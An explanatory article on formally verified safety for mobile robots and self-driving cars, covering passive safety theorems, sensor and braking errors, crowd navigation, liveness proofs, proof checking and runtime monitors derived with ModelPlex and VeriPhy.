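Passive safety requires the indoor robot to brake if somebody walks half a metre behind it, even though driving on would move it away from that person.

Passive orientation safety avoids this. The robot in Theorem 4 of Mitsch and colleagues tests its distance only to obstacles that it could see when it chose its curve. The safety condition is

s ≠ 0 → (‖p − o‖ > 0 ∨ (Visible ≤ 0 ∧ |β| < γ))

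The sign ∨ means "or". Visible is greater than zero if the robot could see the obstacle when it chose the curve, γ is the angular width of its field of view, and β is the angle through which it has turned since then. An obstacle may touch the moving robot only if the obstacle was out of view and the robot is still in the area that it saw.

The robot must therefore be able to stop before it leaves that area, where somebody might be standing just out of view. The field of view extends γ/2 to each side of the robot's heading. When the robot has turned through an angle β on its circle, the straight line back to its starting point makes an angle of β/2 with its original heading. It therefore leaves the field of view when β reaches γ, after driving γ|r| along the arc, with γ in radians. This gives the controller a second test, for the clear distance ahead:

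γ|r| > s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs)

The right-hand side is the static safety distance, which is 0.6025 m for the indoor robot at 1 m/s. With a camera that covers 60°, the robot may accelerate only on curves with a radius above 0.58 m, while with a scanner that covers 180°, a radius of 0.20 m is enough.

This test accounts for the width of the field of view but not its range. On a curve with a radius of 100 m, it allows a robot with a 60° camera 105 m of arc in which to stop, even if the camera can only make out objects 10 m away. Anything beyond that range, or hidden behind a parked van, counts as invisible, and the theorem does not rule out driving into it. A real vehicle would also need to check that it can stop within the distance it sees, and PassAvoid includes such a check.

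### Will unseen obstacles keep clear?

Under Theorem 4, obstacles outside the robot's field of view are responsible for avoiding it. That is reasonable for a driver following a car, who can see it and has to keep a distance anyway. But Mitsch and colleagues give an example in which two robots with narrow forward views drive side by side and their paths cross. Neither sees the other, so they may collide even though both satisfy passive orientation safety.

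Mitsch and colleagues point out that no such collisions would occur if everyone took responsibility for the full 180° ahead, or if lane markings kept the paths apart. The first condition is demanding for other people. Under it, when a car with a 180° view turns right across a cyclist who is slightly behind it, the cyclist should have kept clear, although traffic rules commonly expect the turning driver to check for the cyclist. A child who runs out from between parked cars was also invisible when the car chose its curve.

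Mitsch and colleagues recommend this notion for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, where others can easily tell where the vehicle is going and what it can see. In a station concourse, a passer-by often can't tell where a delivery robot is going or whether its camera covers 60° or 180°.

### Errors in position and speed

Mitsch and colleagues also proved passive safety for robots with inaccurate measurements and brakes. Each proof covers one kind of error and assumes that the error has a known limit.

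Theorem 6 covers errors in position. The controller knows only a measured position p̂, which may be up to Δp away from the true position p. In the worst case the robot is closer to the obstacle than it believes by exactly that amount, so the test becomes

‖p̂ − o‖∞ > s²/(2b) + Vs/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V)) + Δp

For the indoor robot, an error of up to 0.1 m in its measured position raises the required distance from 1.7025 m to 1.8025 m. The error doesn't build up, because the robot remeasures its position every cycle. If the obstacle's position is uncertain too, the software can enlarge the obstacle by that uncertainty.

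Theorem 8 covers errors in speed, for example from a wheel sensor that misreads when the wheels slip. If the robot measures the speed ŝ and may be off by Δs, it has to assume that it is driving at ŝ + Δs:

‖p − o‖∞ > (ŝ + Δs)²/(2b) + V(ŝ + Δs)/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(ŝ + Δs + V))

With a measured speed of 1 m/s and an error of up to 0.1 m/s, the distance is 1.9175 m. The extra 21.5 cm is needed mainly because a robot driving at 1.1 m/s needs about 10 cm more to brake and takes 0.1 seconds longer to stop, during which a person can come another 10 cm closer.

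### Weak brakes

Theorem 7 covers an engine and brakes that deliver only part of what the controller commands. The delivered share can change from cycle to cycle but never falls below Δa. The worst combination is full acceleration followed by the weakest braking, as when a robot speeds up on a dry floor and has to stop on a wet patch. The test becomes

‖p − o‖∞ > s²/(2bΔa) + Vs/(bΔa) + (A/(bΔa) + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(s + V))

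If the brakes may deliver only half the expected deceleration, Δa is 0.5 and the indoor robot needs about 3.30 m. Halving the deceleration doubles both the robot's braking distance and the distance a person can approach while it brakes, so their total grows from 1.5 m to 3 m.

Losing half the braking is also a much larger error than a 10% error in the speed. The table includes a smaller braking loss for comparison.

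| What may be wrong | Distance at 1 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.70 |
| Position, by up to 0.1 m | 1.80 |
| Speed, by up to 0.1 m/s | 1.92 |
| Brakes deliver at least 90% | 1.88 |
| Brakes deliver at least 50% | 3.30 |
| Brakes deliver at least 25% | 6.51 |

A 10% loss of braking adds slightly less to the distance the vehicle needs than a 10% error in speed. But that distance grows ever faster as Δa falls, and no distance is enough if the brakes may fail completely.

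The test in Theorem 7 is the ordinary passive safety test with the weakest braking, bΔa, in place of b, so an operator who entered the weakest braking as b would get the same distance. The theorem adds a proof that this distance is also enough when the braking varies. It doesn't cover a vehicle that skids off its curve, which often happens on the same slippery surfaces that weaken braking.

No theorem in the 2017 paper covers the position error, the speed error and half-strength brakes together. Putting the changes for all three into one formula gives 3.83 m, which is probably right but would need its own proof.

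### Hard limits and probabilities

These theorems assume limits on the errors but nothing about how likely each error within those limits is. The robot is still passively safe even if its measured position is wrong by 0.1 m in the most dangerous direction every time. This is useful because sensor errors often persist. A satellite signal that bounces off a building can shift the measured position the same way for minutes, and a calculation that treated the error in each measurement as independent would underestimate the danger.

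Many sensors, however, have no hard limit on their error. Engineers often describe a sensor by its standard deviation, σ, and use 2σ as the limit. Suppose that errors along the line to the obstacle follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so that 2σ is 0.1 m. In about 2.3% of measurements, the obstacle is then more than 0.1 m closer than measured. If the controller measures 20 times a second, the error exceeds the limit in this direction about once every two seconds, and the theorem does not apply then. The guarantee becomes a probability of safety that the proof doesn't quantify, as it does when the value of V is taken from statistics.

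Widening the limit on position errors adds little to the distance the indoor robot needs. At 5σ, or 0.25 m, that distance is 1.95 m, and the error would exceed the limit in the dangerous direction about once in 48 hours of driving. The 48-hour figure assumes that the normal distribution is accurate for very rare errors, which is hard to confirm.

### Obstacles that the software misses

If the perception software doesn't report a pedestrian, the controller has no position to test, so the theorems on passive safety don't apply, whatever the value of Δp. Theorem 4 does apply, but the pedestrian counts as invisible under it and so gets no protection.

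Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automatic control that had public investigation reports. In three of them the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash cushion in the car's path. In the fourth it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her. (The researchers caution that these failures did not necessarily cause the crashes.)

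Driverless cars usually detect objects with neural networks, which are too complex for this kind of proof. Bansal and colleagues keep the network and add a simpler detector whose limits they can calculate. It uses lidar, a scanner that measures distances with a vertical stack of laser beams. On flat ground, the points where neighbouring beams land form a level line. Where a beam hits an obstacle, the line turns upwards, and the detector reports an obstacle if the slope changes by more than 10°. If at least two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope always changes by more than this. The beams spread out with distance, so a more distant obstacle must be taller to be detected.

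If the simple detector finds an obstacle that the network has missed, and the car might hit it, the car brakes. For obstacles of a given height, let D be the distance within which detection is certain, less a small safety margin. With braking a and a computing delay L, the car can always stop in time if its speed v satisfies

v²/(2a) + vL ≤ D

This is the static safety distance again, without the terms for acceleration. In the researchers' example, the obstacle is at least 0.75 m high, the car brakes at 7.5 m/s² and the delay is 0.01 seconds, which gives a speed limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. D is therefore only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. (The longest computing times that they measured add up to 0.048 seconds. Using that delay lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.)

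The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these as possibly missed. The researchers inspected them by hand and concluded that the detector had found them all. They blamed inaccurate labels in 153 cases, and in the other ten the detector had split one vehicle into two. They then simulated a car whose main software missed a stationary vehicle ahead. Below the speed limit, the outcomes were the same as when the car braked from the first moment.

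The guarantee requires the laser beams to return from whatever they hit, which they may not do from very dark or transparent surfaces. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze reduces the lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In dense fog, a 100 m range therefore shrinks to 1 m, and the speed limit falls to about 3.6 m/s. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, so later steps that filter out false alarms could still discard a real obstacle.

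The simple detector does not detect lanes, so it can stop the car for an obstacle that the car would have passed safely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives it the lanes that the neural network detects. The car then brakes for obstacles the network missed in its own lane, but only releases the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane. In ten simulated drives past an obstacle in the next lane, the older system completed one and the new system seven, with no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both systems stopped in time in all ten drives, while the network alone crashed every time.

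Safety standards normally forbid a safety system from relying on unverified outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither uses the other's output. This is a weak form of independence. In their test system, one network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a single fault could corrupt both, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

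Both systems guarantee safety only for obstacles that stand still or move away, and the 2026 paper describes crossing traffic as an open problem. Extending the guarantee to people who walk at up to 2 m/s would lower the speed limit from 17.7 to about 15.8 m/s, as estimated from the passive safety formula with the same detection distance, braking and delay. Neither paper proves this extended guarantee, and the simple detector would have to report people reliably from every direction.

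## Can a provably safe vehicle still get where it is going?

A provably safe vehicle can reach its goal if others leave it enough room, but no proof can ensure that they do. In one simulation, a passively safe robot took almost nine minutes to travel 23 m against a dense crowd. On a two-lane road, a passively safe car would have to slow almost to a standstill for every oncoming vehicle.

A robot that never moves is safe, so proving that a robot is safe does not show that it can reach its goal. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness theorems, which show that a robot can reach a waypoint or cross an intersection while staying safe. Unlike the safety theorems, these need assumptions about how much others obstruct the robot.

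### Speed limits indoors

The tests for a safe distance also work as speed limits. For the indoor robot (A = b = 1 m/s², ε = 0.05 s) with a clearance of D metres, the limit among stationary obstacles is

s = √(2D + 0.005) − 0.1

and the limit for passive safety, when obstacles may move at 1 m/s, is

s = √(2D + 1.005) − 1.1

The table shows the highest speeds at which the robot may still accelerate. The speeds in the last column account for the extra 1 m that passive friendly safety requires for a walking person to react and stop.

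| Clearance (m) | Stationary obstacles (m/s) | Passive safety (m/s) | Passive friendly safety (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.13 | may not start |
| 1.25 | 1.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 2.5 | 2.14 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3.06 | 2.22 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 4.37 | 3.48 | 3.26 |

Passive safety lowers a vehicle's speed limit much more in tight spaces than in open space. With 10 m of clearance, the limit among stationary obstacles is a quarter higher than the limit for passive safety, but with 0.25 m, as in a doorway, it is almost five times as high.

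### At 50 km/h

Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), brakes at 6 m/s², accelerates at 3 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 seconds. It needs 18.2 m of clearance from a parked car. If other cars may also move at 50 km/h, one could travel 34.2 m toward it in the 2.5 seconds it takes to stop, so the required distance rises to 52.4 m.

This distance applies in every direction, including to an oncoming car in the next lane. When that car passes 2 m away, passive safety limits the vehicle to 0.84 m/s (3 km/h). The simple controller, which can only fully accelerate or fully brake, has to keep braking until the gap exceeds 2.1 m.

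Part of the problem is that the test ignores where the car is heading. Even a lamp post 2 m to the side would limit the car to 15 km/h. The additional test for sharp turns solves this, because it measures the obstacle's distance from the car's path, and the lamp post will never be on that path. This test doesn't help with the oncoming car, which could cover the 2 m between the two cars in 0.14 seconds if it moved sideways at full speed.

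The underlying cause is the assumption that an obstacle may go anywhere. Passive orientation safety relieves the car of responsibility for vehicles behind it, but not for an oncoming vehicle, which the car can see. Mitsch and colleagues write that stopping for every nearby obstacle may be right among pedestrians but is "not helpful when driving on the lanes of a road". Rules based on traffic conventions allow shorter distances by assuming that other drivers behave reasonably.

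### The freezing robot problem

Pedestrians do not keep to lanes, so a robot in a crowd can't rely on such rules. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, which often occurs in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path ahead as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive movements, even though a usable path typically exists. The evasive movements can also be dangerous. In one of Trautman's trials, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

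Trautman shows that a robot can get stuck in a crowd even if it predicts each person's path perfectly. Earlier researchers had tried to improve the predictions because, when these are vague, the area that each person might occupy grows with time until the areas together block every path. But if several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even perfect predictions leave no gap between their paths. In reality they would probably move apart to let the robot through, as they would for another person. A planner that predicts each person separately can't find this path, because the gap opens only as the robot approaches.

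Trautman tested this idea in 488 runs at busy times in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. According to the 2015 journal article *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that expected it. At densities near 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

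A passively safe robot may enter a gap once people have made one, but it can't rely on them to make one. Suppose people stand 1 m apart in a square grid, and the robot is in the middle of four of them. If the robot has a radius of 0.3 m and each person a radius of 0.27 m, the clearance between the robot and each person is about 0.14 m. Passive safety then limits the indoor robot to 0.03 m/s. At that speed it would take more than half a minute to travel a metre, and people might not notice that it needs to get through.

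Dense crowds remain difficult for other methods too. *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 works, lists extremely dense crowds among the open challenges. Success rates are also hard to compare, because many demonstrations do not report controlled crowd densities, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out.

Some learned planners have the opposite problem. The planner in *TASC* (2026) rarely runs out of time but has a collision rate of 17.4% among ten simulated pedestrians. The paper attributes both results to the same training incentives and describes a temporary stop as the safer failure around real people. Learning doesn't reliably prevent freezing either. Six of eight retrained versions stood still with no pedestrians present, although all eight drove normally with one or more.

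Stopping can also bother the people it protects. In trials for *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants interpreted a robot's safe stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort.

### A less pessimistic model of pedestrians

Assuming less extreme behaviour from pedestrians lets a robot move faster while remaining passively safe. *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments* (Liu, Roehm and colleagues, 2017) assumes that pedestrians walk at up to 2 m/s and accelerate in any direction at up to 0.6 m/s². After one second, a person can then be at most 0.3 m from where their current velocity would take them, ignoring measurement errors. Under the assumption used in the dL proofs, the same person could be anywhere within 2 m of their starting point.

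The researchers tested this model against video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. In each of 20,084 test cases, they calculated the area that a person could reach within 1.6 seconds and checked whether the person stayed inside it. The model passed in 98.8% of cases. In 229 of the failures the person moved faster than 2 m/s, and in the other 12 they changed direction too abruptly.

With a pass rate of 98.8%, at least one person in a crowd of 60 would be violating the model about half the time if the failures were independent. They probably aren't, since one runner can cause many failures. Liu and colleagues consider the model suitable for closed sites such as factories, where people can be required to walk and avoid abrupt turns. Elsewhere, they suggest higher limits, or switching to a more cautious model when somebody exceeds them.

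They then simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s in a space of 24 by 30 m. Either 25 or 60 pedestrians walked around it in a loop, and the robot had to travel about 23 m with the flow, across it or against it. The same dynamic window planner steered the robot each time, but one of three safeguards could override it:

- a fixed safety field based on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, which assumes that people may approach at full speed;
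- a passive safety check with the obstacle model of the dL proofs, in which people may move at full speed in any direction;
- a passive safety check with the new pedestrian model.

The table gives the average speeds over ten runs per case, in m/s.

| Crowd and direction | Safety field | Any direction at full speed | New pedestrian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, with the flow | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.04 |
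| 25 people, across | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 25 people, against | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 60 people, with the flow | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 60 people, across | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 60 people, against | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The robot never collided while moving, whichever safeguard it used. The new model helped most when the robot followed a dense flow, because people walking ahead of it could not suddenly turn and rush at it. Against a dense flow, even the new model allowed only 0.15 m/s. With the obstacle model of the dL proofs, the robot took almost nine minutes to travel the 23 m.

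That last result makes the dL proofs look somewhat worse than they are. The safeguard in the experiment always stopped the robot when it found a possible collision, whereas the controller in Theorem 5 can also brake gently or coast. The planner also contributed to the result by treating people as stationary, so the robot took almost the same route every time and only changed its speed.

In other respects, the simulation favored the robot. The pedestrians tried to avoid it, and it knew their positions to within 0.1 m and their velocities to within 0.1 m/s. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tracking software was not yet accurate or reliable enough, especially for velocities. Their model also can't cover a person hidden behind a corner, because the robot can't measure that person's velocity, so it still has to assume the worst case.

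The choice of guarantee also matters when only one person is nearby. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework* (2026) reports tests in which a person walked at a constant 0.8 m/s and never reacted to the robot. With a check designed to keep it safe indefinitely, the robot took wider detours or waited longer, so it needed more time than with a less restrictive check. But the less restrictive check let the robot get close to the person before it began to evade.

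### Why liveness needs limits on others

Average speeds show how a robot performed in particular runs. A liveness theorem would have to show that the robot can reach its goal in every situation the theorem covers, and that is false if the obstacle's behavior is unrestricted. Mitsch and colleagues describe an obstacle that blocks the robot's path, waits for it to plan another, and moves quickly to block that one too.

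The indoor robot is much easier to trap. With the simple controller, it is not allowed to start moving while somebody who might move at 1 m/s is within about 10 cm, so a person can keep it parked by standing next to it. Passive friendly safety requires the robot to leave more room for others, so a person can block it by standing anywhere within 1.10 m.

Mitsch and colleagues list three things that a liveness theorem has to settle:

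- It must say how obstructive others may be. Crossing the robot's path now and then might be acceptable, but trapping it in a corner for ever is not.
- It must exclude conflicting goals. If one robot is supposed to occupy a spot indefinitely and another is supposed to reach it, they cannot both succeed.
- It must define progress. A robot may have to drive away from its goal to get round an obstacle, so its distance from the goal can increase even when it is doing the right thing.

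### Reaching a waypoint

Theorem 11 avoids all three difficulties by leaving out all other agents. A robot starts at rest on a straight, empty lane and has to stop near a waypoint. A longer route is a series of such segments, and the robot stops at each waypoint before it turns towards the next.

If p is the robot's position along the lane, g the waypoint and Δ the permitted error on either side, the theorem states that

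⟨robot⟩(p > g − Δ) ∧ [robot](p < g + Δ)

The diamond part means that at least one run enters the goal region. The box part means that no run overshoots it.

The robot must approach slowly enough to stop inside the region. Suppose it is just short of the region when its controller runs, and is driving at the maximum approach speed V_g. It may travel V_gε before the controller runs again, and then needs V_g²/(2b) to brake. Since the region is 2Δ long, the theorem requires

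V_gε + V_g²/(2b) < 2Δ

With a permitted error of up to 5 cm either way, the indoor robot must approach at less than 0.40 m/s. At 1 m/s, the permitted error would have to be more than 27.5 cm. Mitsch and colleagues describe V_g as a speed limit near the goal, but in their printed model it applies along the whole lane, so a robot that has to stop precisely must drive slowly the whole way.

The proof counts the remaining control cycles, much as the proof for passive friendly safety counts an obstacle's braking steps. A moving robot can reach the region in n cycles if

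p + nεs > g − Δ

At just under 0.40 m/s the indoor robot covers almost 2 cm per cycle, so from 1 m away it needs a little over 50 cycles. After each cycle at that speed, it needs one fewer.

### Arriving on time

Theorem 11 shows only that the robot can arrive. Its controller may also brake at any time and then stay where it is for ever. For Theorem 14, Mitsch and colleagues removed that freedom. The robot has to accelerate when it can do so without rushing past the goal region, and it may choose to stand still only inside the region. Every run then has the robot stopped in the region by the deadline T, provided that

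T > (V_g − s)/A + (g − Δ − p)/V_g + V_g/b + ε

The terms allow time to reach the approach speed, cover the distance, stop, and react. If the indoor robot starts 10 m from the region with an approach speed of just under 0.40 m/s, the deadline must be at least about 26 seconds.

This theorem applies both the box and diamond operators to the same condition. The box means that the condition holds on every run, but this would also be true of a model with no runs, so the diamond is needed to show that a successful run exists.

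The lane is still empty. If someone stood in it for half a minute, the robot could not meet a 26-second deadline without driving into them.

### Crossing an intersection

Theorem 12 adds one other vehicle, whose straight path crosses the robot's at a single point. It states that the two are never at the crossing at the same time and that the robot can get across. The other vehicle may speed up or slow down, but it must never drop below a minimum speed V_min > 0, because otherwise it could stop on the crossing and stay there.

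Suppose the robot is 2 m from the crossing and moving at 1 m/s, so it will arrive in two seconds. The other vehicle is also moving at 1 m/s, can accelerate at 1 m/s², and never drives slower than 0.5 m/s. In two seconds it will travel between 1 m and 4 m. If the other vehicle is more than 4 m from the crossing, the robot can safely go first. If it is less than 1 m away, the robot can keep its speed and pass behind. At distances in between, the robot falls back on collision avoidance and may have to stop and wait.

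The proof divides the drive into two phases. In the first, the other vehicle keeps moving, so it passes the crossing after a finite number of cycles. In the second, the robot accelerates and crosses, even from a standstill. This proof took far more human work than the safety proofs, with a script of 234 lines compared with 12 for passive safety.

Theorem 15 adds a deadline and requires the robot to accelerate fully once the other vehicle has passed. In the example, if that vehicle is 3 m from the crossing, it gets there within six seconds. The robot then needs its reaction time plus up to two seconds to cover its 2 m from a standstill, so it can meet a deadline of just over eight seconds.

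The limit V_min can be arbitrarily low, but the lower it is, the longer the robot may have to wait. At 1 cm/s, the other vehicle could take five minutes to cover those 3 m. The theorems also assume that there is only one other vehicle and that it never turns back. A steady stream of cars could keep the robot waiting indefinitely, even if each drove fast. Mitsch and colleagues mention another assumption that would suit real junctions better, which is that a traffic light limits how long others can block the crossing.

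### Leaving the route to a planner

None of these theorems shows that a robot can find its way through a crowd or around an obstacle in its lane. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) describes liveness for obstacle avoidance as "challenging to even state let alone prove", and instead leaves the choice of waypoints to a separate planner. Its proofs in KeYmaera X show that the robot stays within a given tolerance of the path, obeys its speed limits, and can always still reach the waypoint. Ishii also states safety and liveness for waypoint following, in a model of Autoware's controller. In both cases, a robot that follows its path perfectly will still hit anything standing on the path, unless the planner or another part of the software prevents this.

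## How does a proof about a model apply to a real vehicle?

A proof about a model applies to a real vehicle only if the proof is correct, the vehicle's software makes only decisions the model permits, and the vehicle and everything around it move as the model assumes. Independent checkers make a wrong proof very unlikely. A runtime monitor, which is a check that runs while the vehicle drives, can overrule the software's forbidden decisions. If the physical world departs from the model, the monitor can usually only make the vehicle brake, and by then braking may not be enough.

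### Can the proof be wrong?

KeYmaera X expanded the 12-line script that Mitsch and colleagues wrote for passive safety into 51,956 proof steps, and their 15-line script for passive orientation safety into 173,989. Nobody reads proofs of that length, so the theorems are only as reliable as the program that checks them.

Only a small core of KeYmaera X, the microkernel, can accept a step as proved. Most of the program lies outside the core, where it searches for proofs and simplifies formulas, and errors there can't make a false formula pass. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) explains that the core can be so small because it stores the axioms of dL as ordinary formulas and uses a single rule, uniform substitution, to apply them to particular cases. For example, to apply the axiom for a choice α ∪ β to the robot, the core replaces α with braking and β with the other options.

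*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers used two general-purpose theorem provers, Isabelle and Coq, to show that the core rules of dL derive only true formulas. KeYmaera X could still contain a programming error, so Bohrer and colleagues made it export its proofs and wrote a separate checker, which they verified in Isabelle. A fast version of this checker checked the proof for their example robot in 6.5 seconds. They translated part of the fast version by hand, which could have introduced a mistake, but a false proof would go undetected only if two independent programs both accepted it.

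Arithmetic is the main part of the proof that neither KeYmaera X nor the separate checker verifies. External tools for quantifier elimination do this arithmetic, and they used 229 of the 268 seconds in the passive safety proof. Some solvers produce proofs that can be checked independently, but in 2018 Bohrer and colleagues considered making such solvers fast enough an open problem.

A prover cannot determine whether a formula is the one the engineer needs. It checks the formula in the proof file, and the printed version may differ, as the misprints in the 2017 paper show. Mitsch and colleagues have published their proof files, so an engineer who wants to use a theorem should copy the formula from those files.

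Proofs also go out of date when engineers change the controller. Prebet and Platzer show how to transfer a proof to the new version. If every run of the new controller is also a run of the old one, any property that holds after every run of the old controller also holds for the new one, so only the change needs a proof. But small changes can have large effects. Suppose somebody adds the line "?x = 0; x := 1" to a model, where x starts at zero and appears nowhere else. The line is harmless outside a loop, but inside the control loop x is 1 when the second cycle begins, so the test fails and the model has no runs longer than one cycle. The safety theorem would still be true, but it would cover only the first fraction of a second of driving.

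### Proofs written by language models

KeYmaera X's core checks every step of a proof, so the proof script can come from an unreliable source. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write these scripts. GPT-5 analyses the problem in words, then proposes a script. If KeYmaera X cannot complete the proof with the script, GPT-5 summarizes what went wrong and tries again.

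The researchers tested this on five problems that KeYmaera X could not solve automatically. The problems concerned animal populations, train brakes, a chemical reaction, the coolant of a nuclear power plant and an oscillator. GPT-5 found proofs for all five within eight runs and a budget of $24. When it received a full list of its earlier attempts instead of a summary, it solved only two. A human expert needed three days for the coolant problem.

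In a second test, GPT-5 also had to work out the control rules and some of the starting assumptions, and it succeeded in four of the five cases. People need to check these results more closely, because the user describes the desired solution informally and no prover can check a formula against an informal description. KeYmaera X can still confirm that the rules keep the system safe and always leave the controller a permitted action.

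None of the five problems involves a ground robot. But GPT-5's script for the animal population problem has 49 lines, and the one for passive safety has only 12, so GPT-5 could probably also write proofs like those of Mitsch and colleagues. Verifying a new model would then take less work.

### Deriving a monitor from the model

The controller in a verified model is a few lines long, while the software in a real vehicle may have a complicated planner that changes every month. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) leaves that software unverified and checks its decisions one at a time. If a decision fails the check, the vehicle takes a fail-safe action from the verified model, such as braking. This is a Simplex design, like the one in which a simple lidar detector backs up a neural network.

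The monitor has to detect a bad decision before the vehicle acts on it. If it waited until the safety condition failed, the vehicle would already have hit something. Waiting until the invariant failed would also be too late, because a vehicle that violates the invariant no longer has enough room to brake.

ModelPlex derives such a check from the model by proof. The robot that Bohrer and colleagues used makes a good example, because it drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d and can set its speed v directly. Its controller may choose any speed up to V if the obstacle is at least εV away, and otherwise it must stop:

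(?d ≥ εV; v := ∗; ?0 ≤ v ≤ V) ∪ v := 0

Write v⁺ for the speed that the unverified software proposes. The derivation has four steps:

1. Ask whether the model could have made the same decision. In dL this is ⟨ctrl⟩(v = v⁺), with a diamond because one matching run is enough.
2. Break the program apart with the rules of dL. The choice becomes "or", the tests become conditions, and v⁺ takes the place of the arbitrary value.
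3. Collect what remains, which is pure arithmetic: (d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0.
4. Evaluate this formula in every cycle while the robot drives.

The prover can't prove the formula in step 3 in advance, because the software might output anything. Each successful check during a drive completes the proof for that cycle. The slow computations, such as quantifier elimination, happen before the drive. Evaluating the finished formula takes time proportional to its length.

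(The full derivation begins with the whole loop of control and motion and shows that checking one cycle at a time is enough. The full monitor also checks that the software has reset its clock and hasn't changed the measured distance.)

The formula above is a controller monitor, which checks a decision before it reaches the motors. ModelPlex can also derive a model monitor, which checks that some run of the model leads from one sensor sample to the next within ε seconds. A third kind, the prediction monitor, checks whether the vehicle could become unsafe before the next cycle if its motion deviates from the model by up to a given amount. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a system is safe at the latest sample if it started in a permitted state and has passed the model monitor at every sample.

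### The passive safety monitor

Mitsch and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive a controller monitor from their passive safety model. It requires that the obstacle's measured speed is at most V and that the software has reset its clock. The decision must also match one of the controller's three options:

- brake: a⁺ = −b, with the curve unchanged
- stay stopped: s = 0, a⁺ = 0 and ω⁺ = 0
- accelerate: a⁺ = A, r⁺ ≠ 0, ω⁺r⁺ = s, and the obstacle is farther away than the passive safety distance

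Suppose the indoor robot is driving at 1 m/s, and the nearest person is 1.75 m due north and walking at 0.8 m/s. The software proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² on a curve with a radius of 2 m, turning at 0.5 radians per second. The monitor accepts the decision because the curve fits the robot's speed (0.5 × 2 = 1) and 1.75 m is more than the required 1.7025 m.

Suppose the person is 1.65 m away and the software makes the same proposal. The distance is too short for accelerating, and the proposal matches neither of the other options, so the monitor rejects it and the robot brakes. It has enough room, since full braking from 1 m/s requires 1.50 m.

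The monitor also rejects some safe decisions. With the person 1.75 m away, the robot could safely coast, but the monitor rejects this because the robot never coasts in any run of this model. A monitor derived from Theorem 5, which allows intermediate accelerations, would accept the decision.

Exact equations cause a similar problem. If the software proposes to turn at 0.49 radians per second, ω⁺r⁺ is 0.98 instead of 1, and the monitor rejects a curve that differs only slightly from the permitted one. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that monitors for exact models are likely to trigger the fail-safe action often. They recommend including the expected errors in the model and deriving the monitor from that model.

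The limit on the obstacle's speed applies whatever the robot decides, so if the person runs at 1.2 m/s, even braking fails the check. The robot should still brake, since it has no better option, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stop in time.

### When a monitor reacts too late

A controller monitor can stop a bad decision before it takes effect, but a monitor for unexpected motion detects the motion only after it has happened.

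For example, if V is set to 1 m/s and a cyclist approaches the indoor robot at 4 m/s, the monitor can report the excessive speed at once. But to stop in time from 1 m/s, the robot would have to start braking while the cyclist is still more than 4.5 m away.

Faulty brakes are worse, because the fail-safe action depends on them. Suppose the robot starts to brake 0.6 m from a wall, on a wet floor where it gets only half the expected deceleration. After 0.05 seconds its speed is 0.975 m/s instead of 0.95 m/s, and a sufficiently precise model monitor reports the difference. The robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the warning changes nothing, and it hits the wall at about 0.63 m/s.

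A prediction monitor could have prevented this collision if its designer had allowed for brakes that deliver only half the expected deceleration. It would have made the robot start braking at least 1 m from the wall. The theorem on weak brakes uses the same remedy, and both require a known limit on how weak the brakes can be. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no guarantee is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

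An obstacle could also move too fast and slow down again between two measurements, and the monitor would register only where it ended up. A monitor cannot detect a pedestrian whom the perception software has missed.

### From a formula to machine code

Even a correct monitor formula can give wrong answers on a computer, because the formula uses real numbers and computers round them. The VeriPhy tools of Bohrer and colleagues turn a verified model into a monitor in machine code and prove that each translation preserves safety.

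VeriPhy stores each number as an interval between two 32-bit integers that is certain to contain the true value. A comparison can therefore be true, false or unknown. For example, if one quantity is between 5.4 and 5.6 and the other is exactly 5.5, it is unknown which is larger. The monitor treats "unknown" as a failed check, so rounding can cause unnecessary braking but never an unsafe decision. CakeML, a compiler that has been proved correct, then produces the machine code.

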